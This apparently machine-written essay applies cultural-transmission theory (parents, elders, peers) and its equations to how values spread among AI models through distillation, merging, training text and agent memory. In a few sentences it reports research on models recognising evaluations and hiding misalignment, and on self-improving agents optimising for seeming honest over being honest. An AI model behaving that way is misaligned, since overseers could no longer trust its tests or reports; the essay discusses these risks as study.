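# Vertical, Oblique and Horizontal Transmission of Values among AI Systems

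## What are the three modes of transmission, and what is a value in an AI system?

Cultural transmission is the passing on of skills, beliefs, customs and values through learning rather than genes. The usual way of classifying it comes from the geneticist Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman, who distinguished three groups a person can learn from: parents, other members of the older generation, and people of the same generation. Whom people learn from affects how fast a population changes and how long its habits last.

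AI systems now learn from one another too. Developers build new models with the help of older ones, train them on text that people wrote, and deploy them alongside other AI systems. Values may spread in any of these ways. To judge whether the human scheme applies to AI systems, we first need to define its terms and what could count as a value in a machine.

### Parents, elders and peers

Cultural traits can be transmitted in three ways. Learning from parents is vertical transmission, learning from "others of the parental generation" is oblique transmission, and learning from one's own cohort is horizontal transmission (Shen and Feldman, 2021, *Cultural versus biological inheritance*). These terms came out of work by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman that grew out of a dispute over race and intelligence. Around 1970, the psychologist Arthur Jensen and the engineer William Shockley were arguing that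 IQ is mainly genetic because it has high heritability, a statistic that researchers calculated from the resemblance between relatives. In 1973, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman showed mathematically that a trait children learn from their parents can also appear highly heritable. They set out the full scheme in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981).

The terms come from epidemiology, where they describe how a disease spreads. According to the textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission*, the terms also suit culture because it can spread by several routes, as infection does, whereas human genes pass only from parent to child.

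Feldman said in an interview with Kubota (2017) that people tend to take religious attitudes and political preferences from their parents, and tastes in entertainment, food and clothing from their peers. Learning from a teacher is the standard example of oblique transmission. A student who keeps her parents' religion, picks up a teacher's love of chess and dresses like her friends has learned in all three ways.

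Oblique and horizontal learning can be hard to tell apart because generations overlap. The online tutorial *Model 6* points this out with the example of a cousin ten years older, who could be an elder or a peer. Many researchers also use "vertical" for learning from either parents or unrelated elders, as does *Context congruence*, a study of associative learning. The narrower sense, which covers only parents, is more useful for AI because an earlier model and a library of human writing are very different sources.

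Resemblance alone does not prove that one person learned from another. In a 1982 study, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues gave American students, their parents and their friends the same questionnaire. Students' answers correlated with their parents' at 0.57 on religion and 0.32 on politics, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while correlations with friends ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, repeated the exercise with 1,905 Australian students and 4,000 of their relatives and friends. Family resemblance was again strong for religiosity and politics, and weaker for music, reading and media use. But parents also share genes with their children, friends choose each other partly because they are already alike, and everyone in a town may watch the same programmes. Two AI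 models can likewise agree because their developers used the same text. With models, unlike with children, researchers can train two copies that differ only in the suspected source.

### How the source changes with age

Few people learn by one mode all their lives. *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024) reviewed some forty years of research, much of it from the Congo Basin, and found a rough sequence. Until about the age of four, children stay close to their parents and learn mostly from them. In one study of the Aka, a people of the Central African Republic, parents provided 71% of the teaching that observers saw infants receive. From about five to twelve, children spend their days in mixed-age playgroups and learn largely from one another. From about thirteen, they still spend time with peers but turn more to adults other than their parents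 to learn difficult skills, such as spear hunting or making a canoe.

How strong each stage looks depends heavily on the research method. Adults asked to look back credit their parents with much of what they learned, but when researchers follow children and record who teaches them, parents do very little of the teaching. The percentages below come from the reanalysis by Hewlett and colleagues, with relatives and non-relatives combined.

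| Group and method | Parents | Grandparents and earlier generations | Same generation | Other adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' men (Bolivia), interviews about 81 skills | 46 | 9 | 21 | 18 |
| Aka, middle childhood, observation | 14 | 2 | 56 | 27 |
| Aka, adolescence, observation | 14 | 0 | 28 | 58 |
| BaYaka (Republic of the Congo), middle childhood, observation | 11 | 1 | 74 | 14 |
| BaYaka, adolescence, observation | 5 | 0 | 86 | 9 |
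| BaYaka, adolescence, interviews about spear hunting | 19 | 4 | 0 | 78 |

(Rounding, and gaps in the original figures for the Tsimane', keep some rows from adding up to 100.)

These rows compare different peoples, ages and skills, so the gap between them is not all due to method. For example, the Aka observers counted every kind of learning, while the BaYaka observers counted only the teaching of subsistence skills. That may partly explain why Aka adolescents fit the third stage and BaYaka adolescents, who learned overwhelmingly from their peers, do not. Answers also differ within a single people. Among the Chabu of Ethiopia, 80% of 50 adult men mentioned their father when asked how they had learned to hunt with a spear. When 28 adolescent boys were asked with whom they would like to go spear hunting, 14% mentioned their father and 42% mentioned another adult.

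Interviews probably overstate how much parents teach, because adults are summing up a lifetime, parents are the first to introduce most skills, and answers may reflect local ideas about who ought to teach. Memory also biases the answers. Jang and Redhead (2025), in *Transmission Networks of Long-term and Short-term Knowledge in a Foraging Society*, asked all 132 inhabitants of a BaYaka village who had shared knowledge with whom. People were better at remembering whom they had taught than who had taught them, especially for foraging skills. Observation tends to understate parents' teaching, because a researcher usually follows a child for four to eight hours during the day and misses whatever parents pass on at night.

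An AI model's own account of where it got a preference deserves similar distrust, because the model is producing more text when it answers. Records of its training are better evidence. The studies also deal mostly with skills. Norms and religious beliefs are harder to observe, and Hewlett and colleagues think that children grasp the basics early but gain depth in adolescence, from older adults outside the family. The age sequence is therefore only a rough guide to how people acquire values.

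### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program made up of many simple connected units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model makes fewer errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train AI models in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict a vast body of text, piece by piece, over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about the world and about how people write, but it has no settled way of behaving towards a user.

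In post-training, developers may show the model examples of good answers and train it to produce similar ones. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever tendencies earned a reward. If people's judgments of the answers determine the reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, their preferences influence the model.

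Distillation is a shortcut that uses one model to train another. A "student" learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger and more capable. In some versions, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which carry more information than the word it produced. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

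A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its context varies. The context is the text available to the model while it runs, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents, messages from other AI systems and whatever the model itself has written so far. All of it can influence the next output. Space is limited, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises developers to treat context as a finite resource because models recall its contents less accurately as it grows.

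An agent is a running model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program for editing files, often over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act and so directly affect their surroundings and other systems.

Many agents also have persistent memory, meaning notes that outlast a session. In the version Anthropic documents for Claude, the model can create, change and delete files in a directory and read them in later sessions. Whoever runs the application stores these files outside the model.

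Changes to a model can therefore last for very different lengths of time. Suppose a user persuades a purchasing agent to favour small local suppliers. If nothing is stored, the preference ends with the context, and the next session starts from the same weights as before. If the agent writes the preference into its memory, it reappears in every later session that reads the note, until someone deletes the note. If the developer trains the model on thousands of such conversations, the preference can enter the weights. Every copy of the model then has it until further training removes it. People have no such clean divide between these kinds of change, because a memorable talk with a friend alters the same brain they use in later conversations.

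### Defining and measuring a value

A value in an AI system is a disposition to favour some acts or outcomes over others, measured by what the model says or does across many situations. This definition leaves open whether the model feels or believes anything. It also allows us to apply the theory of human cultural evolution to AI, since Feldman counts values, along with attitudes and norms, among the learned traits that theory covers.

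The words "across many situations" matter because a single kind of behaviour can mislead. Feldman's example is China's birth control programme. People quickly began having fewer children, but early surveys found that they still wanted about three. It took perhaps a generation for most people to want two or fewer, and the wish for a son did not change at the same time. Someone who counted only births would have reported a change in values years too early. Similarly, a model that refuses one request may just be following an instruction in its context or reacting to the request's wording.

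The simplest way to measure a model's values is to give it survey questions, often the same ones that pollsters ask people. Researchers record the model's answers, or the probability it assigns to each option, and can compare the results with those from a human population. This method takes few resources, but it captures only stated values, and a change in the wording or the order of the options can shift the result.

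Forced choice is a more demanding test, in which the model must pick one of two outcomes, such as saving its user money or warning a stranger. Researchers repeat this over hundreds of pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. If the model picks A over B and B over C, it should also pick A over C. Researchers can rank the outcomes if the choices are consistent. Inconsistent choices suggest that the model has no stable preference, even though the format makes it answer every time.

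Simulated tasks come closest to measuring conduct. Researchers give an agent a job, some tools and a set of invented files or emails, then make two goals conflict and watch what it does. Such tests take effort to build, and a model may recognise them as tests. Casper and colleagues list this among the problems that most need research, since a model that can tell it is being tested may hide its misalignment, meaning aims at odds with those its developers intended. Evidence for a value is therefore strongest when a model's answers, choices and conduct all agree. A shift in survey answers alone is weaker evidence, and should count only as a change in the model's answers until someone has checked its conduct.

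Values also differ from conventions. A convention is an arbitrary rule that is worth following because others follow it, such as driving on the left. A British driver switches to the right in France, but an honest one would not start stealing on learning that the locals steal. This suggests testing whether an AI agent's behaviour changes when other agents change theirs. If several agents earn a reward for using the same name for an object, each has good reason to drop the name once the rest have. An agent that values telling users the truth should keep doing so even after learning that other agents lie.

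Some cases fall in between. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, children who do not share can face public mockery. A child who shares only to escape ridicule is responding to what others do, though the rule is hardly arbitrary, since it feeds people. An adult who shares when nobody is looking has a value, but on most days an observer could not tell the adult's motive from the child's. Research on software agents often uses the word "norm" for both kinds of behavior. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, for example, applies the vertical, oblique and horizontal modes to the spread of norms between agents. The word is too broad for the question of values. A group of agents that settles on a shared name has shown that it can coordinate, but persuading it to abandon honesty may still be much harder.

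## Who counts as the parent, the elder and the peer of an AI model?

We know who a child's parents are before we ask what she learned from them. An AI model has no biological parents, so someone has to decide which of its many sources count as parents.

Most sources can be classified by their age and by whether a developer picked them. A source is older than the learner if it was complete before the learner's training began. An older source that a developer deliberately picked to build the learner is a parent, and an older source that reached the learner without anyone picking it is an elder. A source from the learner's own generation is a peer.

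Developers collect human text on purpose, but they choose a collection rather than the individual people who wrote it. A company that trains on a large part of the web has not chosen any particular blogger whose posts are included. The people who rate a model's answers during post-training are harder to classify, because developers hire them and tell them what to look for. They would count as parents if the term were not limited to earlier models. They fit better among the elders. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) implies this when it compares the model to a student who offers many solutions and the raters to teachers who select the best.

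| Channel | Mode | What changes | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training of an older model's weights | Vertical | Weights | Once per new version; lasts until further training removes it |
| Distillation from a teacher the developer chose | Vertical | Weights | As above |
| An earlier model writes or grades training data | Vertical | Weights | As above |
| Merging | Vertical, with several parents | Weights | Immediate, with no further training; lasts as above |
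| Human text | Oblique | Weights in training; context if the model reads the text while running | Years or centuries of writing, learned over weeks or months |
| Other developers' model outputs found on the web | Oblique | Weights | Months or years from publication to training |
| Messages between agents | Horizontal within a generation | Context | Seconds to hours; ends with the session unless something stores it |
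| Notes left for later sessions | Horizontal if the same model reads them, oblique if a newer one does | Context | Until someone deletes the note |

Most public models now have at least one parent. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, and that most were further-trained, distilled or merged versions of a few originals. In documented cases, models also wrote over 98% of the data that leading developers used to shape their systems' behaviour.

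### Hard cases

When the purchasing agent stores a note recording a preference for small local suppliers, the type of transmission depends on which model reads it later. If the same model reads the note next week, the writer and reader belong to one generation and the influence is horizontal. If the company has moved the application to a newer model by then, the reader is learning from an elder, even though the note has not changed. That influence is oblique rather than vertical because the note played no part in building the newer model.

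Brinkmann and colleagues define social learning as learning influenced by observing another individual or its products. By this definition, when a session reads a note left by an earlier session of the same model, it is learning socially if each session counts as an individual, and using memory if not. There is a good case for counting each session as an individual, because the later one has nothing of the earlier one except what the note contains, like a nurse reading the night shift's handover sheet.

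A teacher model from another company is harder to place. Suppose a start-up trains its model on answers from a larger company's model. The larger model is a parent if that term covers any earlier model that a developer deliberately used, but it is an elder if a parent must come from the same developer, as a child's parents come from the same family. The word "teacher" adds to the confusion, since a schoolteacher is the standard example of an elder in the human scheme.

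The broader definition is more useful here, because distillation changes the student's weights in the same way no matter who owns the teacher. But kinship can still matter. Hewlett and colleagues found that about half of what hunter-gatherer children and adolescents learned from peers and non-parental adults came from people unrelated to them. They argue that earlier studies seldom separated relatives from non-relatives, and so underestimated how strongly families conserve culture. Models from one company may likewise share training text and written rules, so a student can resemble an in-house teacher for reasons other than distillation.

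With text from the web, only the developer's intention may separate an elder from a parent. A rival's chatbot is an elder if a crawler happens to collect answers that people copied from it onto a forum, but it is a parent if the developer questions it a million times and trains on the replies, even though some of the text could be identical. Developers also cannot always tell machine text from human text. Brinkmann and colleagues cited an estimate that many supposedly human texts on crowd-sourcing platforms were already written with a machine's help, and they thought it inevitable that future models would train on a mixture of the two. The source in the table's row for human text is therefore becoming less purely human.

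If a developer trains a model further on the output of a contemporary, the contemporary is hard to classify because it is not older than the model, yet the developer chose it. Gilestro treats the retrained model as a member of a new generation, which makes the contemporary its parent, and treats merging the same way. This convention is sensible, and it means that peers influence a model mainly through its context, while parents and elders also influence its weights.

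This tidy division no longer holds when models train side by side. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing systems in which agents learn against one another, so each agent's behaviour changes the data the others learn from. Those agents are peers, and their weights change throughout training.

Newer models can also influence older ones, much as parents pick up slang from their children. For example, if a company adds its latest model to a team of agents that run on last year's, the older models will read the newer one's messages. The table omits this kind of influence because the three modes cover only sources that are older than the learner or the same age.

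### What human families lack

The simulation in *Model 6* gives every child two parents. If both have a trait, the child has it too. If only one does, the child acquires it half the time, adjusted for any bias towards or against the trait. An AI model can have a single parent, which Gilestro compares to asexual reproduction. In principle, it could also have thousands, if a developer trained it on the pooled outputs of that many other models.

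In Gilestro's mathematical model, a child that learns from the average of its parents' outputs should show a rare trait equally often however many parents it has. If a share *q* of the available parents has the trait, and each of those shows it with probability *p*, the child should show it with probability *q* × *p*. A larger group is more likely to include a parent with the trait, but each parent then has less influence on the average, and the two effects cancel. If exactly one parent in a thousand has the trait, the child should show it a thousandth as often as that parent does.

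The developer chooses which models become parents together, within limits that the market sets. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes this reproduction as "semi-directed" because models with high benchmark scores attract more users and funding, and so leave more descendants. Developers can also pair models from different generations. Gilestro merged small language models with their own ancestors from three generations back, the equivalent of great-grandparents in a human family.

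AI models may come to do some of the selection themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and the better-adapted ones multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, an individual generates several variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best for further learning.

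Human culture is already Lamarckian in this sense, because people teach what they have learned. But a person can't make twenty versions of herself and continue as the best one. AI agents have begun to do something close to this. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the changes that work. The risk is that the test measures the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao prove within their model that when an agent scores its variants against the wrong target, generating more variants only brings it to that target faster, while its measured performance keeps improving. For example, an agent that selected its successors for sounding honest could become very good at sounding honest without necessarily becoming more honest.

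Copies of a model have no close human parallel. A company can run the same weights thousands of times at once. Identical twins share their genes but each has to learn to read, whereas copies share everything that training put into the weights and differ only in their context. They may therefore agree without having communicated. If a thousand copies favour the same supplier, that is poor evidence that any of them persuaded another. To test for persuasion, a researcher would have to compare copies that exchanged messages with copies that worked alone.

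### Machine culture

Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for "culture mediated or generated by machines". They define culture as information that can affect individuals' behaviour and that individuals acquire from others through social transmission. Culture evolves because people's habits and ideas vary, pass from one person to another, and catch on or die out. They argue that machines now affect all three processes.

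Their example of new variation is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would have a one in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after that match. Players copied the program and also began to find moves that neither it nor earlier players had made.

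Language models transmit what people wrote, including assumptions about whether a nurse is a man or a woman. Selection runs both ways, since recommendation systems choose what people see, and people choose which model answers to reward. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest studying training on human feedback as "cultural selection on AI".

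In most of these examples, a person is either the source or the recipient of the influence. Machine-to-machine influence is a small part of the 2023 argument, and it appears mainly in the prediction that models would train on text that earlier models had helped to write. The parent, elder and peer scheme expands that part of the argument.

The scheme also doesn't cover what a system discovers for itself, as AlphaGo's successor did. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and rediscovered human strategies before going beyond them. Reinforcement learning might similarly instil some of a language model's values by trial and error, so a search for the source of a value should allow for the possibility that no one passed it on.

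### Are language models learners or libraries?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a large model is a technology through which people learn from other people, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than an individual that learns from others. A language model condenses what many people wrote, much as a market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, only people create new beliefs and values, and the technology transmits and organises them.

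The argument builds on *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), which describes models as an efficient way to pass information from one group of people to another. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi restated the argument in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which calls it a "category error" to treat these models as emerging agents with motives of their own.

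Part of this is now out of date, because AI systems have since done work unlike anything a library has done. Farrell and colleagues conceded that an artificial system might one day explore the world and discover truths as people do, but thought that all existing systems were very far from it. Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026 roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents spent about 88 hours sharing findings and building on one another's work. The agents reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. They then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

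AI systems that learn socially also existed before the objection was made. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) built agents that followed a human along a rewarding route in a simulated world and could still retrace it after the human had left. But these agents were not language models, and they learned a route rather than a value. The OpenAI agents were working on a mathematical problem. Neither case shows an AI system originating a value, so that part of the objection still holds.

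If models only passed values on and never originated them, the three modes would still apply, because they describe the path a value takes, wherever it began. A developer who wanted to know why a model flatters its users would still have to check the model's predecessors, training text and context. But every chain of parents would eventually lead back to a human writer, rater or developer.

The comparison with print also overlooks post-training, which can make a model refuse to write a pamphlet that a press would print. A developer can then use that model's answers to train the next one. James Evans, one of the original objectors, has shifted a little. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) still classes AI as a cultural and social technology, but also calls the same model "a new actor rewriting" the culture it measures.

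### Are there stable values to transmit?

One can also accept that models learn but doubt that they hold stable values. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology to American systems (GPT-4o, with DALL-E 3 for drawing) and Chinese ones (ERNIE 4.5, with iRAG-1.0). They ran each task 100 times for every combination of developer's country and prompt language.

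In one task the model had to choose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because they go together in a scene, while Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. The models showed the opposite pattern, with the American model averaging 8.10 on a scale of scene-based pairing and the Chinese model 6.04. The Chinese model was further from the East Asian pattern when prompted in Chinese, scoring 5.30 compared with 6.78 in English.

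In another task, the model rated how often it would ideally like to feel various emotions. The Chinese model prompted in English gave calm, pleasant emotions the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a cheerful, helpful manner. They conclude that such cultural patterns are regularities in output, not "internalized beliefs, values, or stable mental schemas".

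These results are a good reason not to give a model a nationality, but they are weaker evidence that models have no values. The tasks tested styles of thinking and preferred feelings but not conduct, and the sample was one set of systems from each country. A rating that comes back identical 100 times is also very consistent, though it may be shallow and a different wording might change it.

Defining a value as a disposition that holds across many situations resolves much of the problem. The Chinese model's taste in pairings changes with the language, so it is not a value and its transmission needs no explanation. A disposition that survived changes of wording, language and task would count as a value, and one could then ask where it came from. The developer's country would be a poor first guess. Hu and colleagues suspect that American and Chinese models have grown alike because they train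 on overlapping web text and towards similar standards of helpfulness and safety. If so, the two share many of their elders. But the study compared models at a single point in time, and only a comparison of successive versions could show whether they are converging.

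## What does the theory predict about speed and stability?

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's mathematics deals with change over time, including questions such as whether American and Chinese models are becoming more alike. Their equations calculate the share of a population that will have a trait at the next step from the share that has it now. Vertical, oblique and horizontal transmission differ in who can be a source of the trait and in how long a step lasts.

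In the simplest equations, an individual either has a trait or lacks it. Values in AI models come in degrees, so a researcher using these equations has to set a threshold. For example, a model might count as honest if it tells users an unwelcome truth in at least nine out of ten test cases.

### Two parents

Let *u* be the share of the population with the trait, and suppose parents pair at random. The table shows how common each kind of pair is and how likely its child is to acquire the trait.

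| Mother | Father | Share of all pairs | Child's chance of acquiring the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it | Has it | *u*² | *b*₃ |
| Has it | Lacks it | *u*(1 − *u*) | *b*₂ |
| Lacks it | Has it | *u*(1 − *u*) | *b*₁ |
| Lacks it | Lacks it | (1 − *u*)² | *b*₀ |

To find the share in the next generation, *u*′, we multiply the last two columns row by row and add up the results. Suppose that two carriers always transmit the trait (*b*₃ = 1) and two non-carriers never do (*b*₀ = 0). If *B* stands for the sum of the two one-parent chances, *b*₁ + *b*₂, then

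*u*′ = *u*² + *B* × *u*(1 − *u*)

Since *u*² is the same as *u* − *u*(1 − *u*), this becomes

*u*′ = *u* + (*B* − 1) × *u*(1 − *u*)

If *B* = 1, the last term vanishes and the share stays constant, whether the trait is rare or common. This happens when children of mixed couples are equally likely to copy either parent, and also when they always copy their mothers. The trait spreads to everyone if *B* is above 1 and dies out if *B* is below 1. We call *B* − 1 the trait's advantage.

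The size of each change also depends on *u*(1 − *u*), which is largest when half the population has the trait and tiny when almost everyone or almost no one has it. The trait therefore spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve. For example, if each one-parent chance is 0.6, the advantage is 0.2, and a trait that starts at 1% of the population reaches 6% after 10 generations, 29% after 20, 75% after 30 and 99% after 46.

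This version of the theory suits an AI model that a developer merges from two others or trains on the outputs of two teachers. The advantage helps a value spread only when the parents differ. In *Model 6*, if a share *m* of couples pair up because they already match, the advantage is multiplied by 1 − *m*. If 40% of couples do so, a value would take about 77 generations instead of 46 to spread from 1% to 99%. A developer who combines only models that already agree should expect little change in the values they share.

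### Peers

In the horizontal part of *Model 6*, each individual meets *n* peers per round. If at least one of them has the trait, an individual without it adopts it with probability *s*:

*u*′ = *u* + *s*(1 − *u*) × [1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ]

With one contact per round, the term in square brackets equals *u*, and the equation is the two-parent one with *s* in place of *B* − 1. An advantage of 0.2 again takes the trait from 1% to 99% in 46 steps, but each step is now a round of contact rather than a generation. If developers released a new generation of models every six months, 46 generations would take 23 years. Agents that exchanged messages once a minute would complete 46 rounds in 46 minutes.

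Both routes produce the same curve, so its shape is poor evidence of how a trait spread. Aoki (2002), in *Cultural Transmission in Humans*, notes that biased horizontal transmission may account for the S-shaped curve in farmers' adoption of hybrid seed corn. The curve alone could not rule out transmission from parents.

The trait spreads faster when individuals have more contacts, mainly at the start. With five peers per round instead of one, it passes 50% after 8 rounds rather than 25, and 99% after 26 rather than 46. Early on, extra contacts help because most individuals would otherwise meet no carrier. Towards the end, nearly everyone meets one, and about 20% of those still without the trait adopt it each round, whether they meet one peer or five.

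*Vertical and horizontal transmission* uses a slightly different rule, in which each carrier an individual meets has a separate chance of converting it. Under that rule, two peers who each succeed 10% of the time spread a trait about as fast as two parents with an advantage of 0.2. Peers are faster per step only when there are more than two, or when each succeeds more often.

Both rules assume that nobody who adopts the trait ever drops it. That is a poor assumption for AI agents, which lose whatever their context held when a session ends. Suppose a share *d* of the carriers loses the trait each round. With one contact per round,

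*u*′ = *u* + *s* × *u*(1 − *u*) − *du*

Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections that people can catch again after recovering. If *d* is smaller than *s*, the share of agents with the trait settles at 1 − *d*/*s*. With *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.05, that is 75%. If *d* is equal to or larger than *s*, the trait dies out because agents lose it at least as fast as it can spread.

Parents and peers can also favour opposite traits. *Model 6* gives the example of smoking, with a parental bias of 0.2 against it and a peer bias of 0.1 towards it. With 10% of parents matching and one round of contact with five peers per generation, the population settles at about 61% smokers. Adding a second round per generation to the same equations leads to everyone smoking. This happens because, when non-smokers are rare, the parents' bias can increase their number by at most 18% per generation, while two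 rounds of peer contact convert about 19% of them to smoking.

Peer influence won't necessarily outweigh a developer's, even though a developer corrects a model's values mostly during training and the model's agents may exchange messages thousands of times before the next version. In the smoking example, children inherit habits that their parents picked up from peers, but an AI agent's successor inherits a preference from the agent's context only if a developer trains it on what the agent wrote.

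Peer influence can help self-sacrificing traits spread, as well as harmful ones. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* models all three modes of transmission in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperation can spread when it is rare if its benefits to other cooperators, plus any bias towards copying cooperative peers, outweigh what cooperators give up. If peers are biased towards copying defectors, cooperation and defection can coexist indefinitely.

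### One parent

Many AI models have one main predecessor. An early paper by Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, covers a similar case, in which only one parent teaches. Every child starts out unskilled, and its chance of learning the skill depends on whether the teaching parent has it. Their full model also includes genes and survival. Without those,

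*u*′ = *au* + *c*(1 − *u*)

For AI, *a* is the chance that a successor keeps a trait its predecessor had, and *c* is the chance that it gains one its predecessor lacked, perhaps from new training text. The share stops changing when losses equal gains, which happens at

*u*\* = *c* / (1 − *a* + *c*)

With *a* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.01, this is 0.01/0.06, or about 17%. The share is this low, even though 95% of successors keep the trait, because a carrier is five times as likely to lose it as a non-carrier is to gain it. The two flows therefore balance only when non-carriers are five times as numerous as carriers.

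Each generation multiplies the distance from this level by *a* − *c*, here 0.94, so the distance halves in about 11 generations. If every model had the trait at first, 59% would have it after 11 generations and about 20% after 50. The starting point does not affect where the population ends up.

More accurate copying slows this decline but doesn't necessarily change where it ends. If both kinds of error became ten times rarer (*a* = 0.995 and *c* = 0.001), the trait would still settle at 17%, but its distance from that level would take about 115 generations to halve. A developer comparing one model with the next could easily miss a decline this slow.

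The equation assumes that carriers and non-carriers leave equally many successors. In Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza's model, the skill can help its owner survive. The equivalent in AI is a trait that makes developers more likely to build on a system that has it. Suppose carriers leave 1 + *f* times as many successors as non-carriers, and no successor gains the trait unless its predecessor had it. The trait then persists only if *a*(1 + *f*) is greater than 1. With *a* = 0.95, carriers must leave just over 5% more successors than non-carriers, and leaving 10% more would keep the trait at 45% of the population.

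### Elders

Ram, Liberman and Feldman (2019), in *Vertical and oblique cultural transmission fluctuating in time and in space*, add elders to a population in which carriers have more offspring. A child copies its parent with probability *r* and otherwise copies a random adult of the parent's generation. If carriers have 1 + *f* times as many offspring,

*u*′ = *u* + *r* × *f* × *u*(1 − *u*) / (1 + *fu*)

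The change is proportional to *r* because larger families make a trait more common only through children who copy their parents. Children who copy random adults reproduce the trait's existing share. With a 20% advantage and purely vertical learning, a trait takes 51 generations to go from 1% to 99%. If half the learning is oblique, it takes about twice as long. By the same reasoning, competition between AI models would change their values more slowly if those values came mostly from human text.

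A library differs from a generation of adults, though, because old texts stay in it. To allow for this, suppose a new model takes the trait from its predecessor with probability *r*, and otherwise from a body of text in which a fixed share *t* of passages show it:

*u*′ = *ru* + (1 − *r*)*t*

The share of models with the trait moves towards *t*, whatever it was at first. If *r* = 0.9, its distance from *t* halves in six or seven generations. Text that all developers use should therefore pull their models towards the same values and bring back a trait that one generation happened to lose. This effect lasts only while the text stays much the same, and text written by earlier models could slowly change it.

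Human elders can have a similar effect without a library. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, simulated populations of 25 to 100 people in five age groups. Under oblique transmission, the oldest group could influence everyone younger, so whatever was common among its members tended to spread to the younger groups. With frequent contact and frequent copying errors, this made the whole population more uniform than the other modes did. Horizontal transmission left each age group fairly uniform but different from the others. The AI equivalent would be teams of agents that develop their own habits despite having learned from the same text.

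### Chance

The equations so far describe very large populations. In a small one, a trait's share also changes by chance, which biologists call random drift. Suppose ten new models each copy one of ten older models, chosen at random, and only one of the older models has the trait. The chance that none of the new models copies it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 1,000 new models and 1,000 older ones, 100 of which have the trait, the chance of losing it in one generation is practically zero.

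If a trait has no advantage and copying is exact, drift continues until all models or none have the trait. The chance that it becomes universal equals its starting share, so a trait in one model out of ten has a 10% chance. Ram and colleagues show that an advantage in reproduction improves those odds only to the extent that learning is vertical.

Drift matters for AI because most models descend from a few original ones, and chance has a larger effect when one teacher has many pupils. A quirk could become widespread because the model that had it happened to be a popular starting point for others. The equations also assume that individuals copy each variant in proportion to how common it is, which conformist learners do not.

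### When parents are the better source

How fast a trait spreads is a separate question from whether it is worth copying. In *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, McElreath and Strimling (2008) asked when natural selection would favour learning from parents over learning from other adults. In their model, individuals could also learn on their own, at some loss of fitness, and environmental changes sometimes made all existing behaviour outdated.

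The case for copying parents is that they have succeeded in having children. Suppose a village has three couples. Both partners in the first couple have a useful habit, and they have four children. One partner in the second couple has the habit, and they have three children. Neither partner in the third couple has it, and they have two children. Half of the adults have the habit, but a child who copies one of its parents at random acquires it 61% of the time, compared with 44% for a child who copies a random adult other than its parents.

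This benefit disappears if the habit affects children's survival to adulthood rather than the number of births. All families then have the same number of births, so being born is no evidence that one's parents had the better habit. Parents are then worth copying only if they are easier than others to copy accurately.

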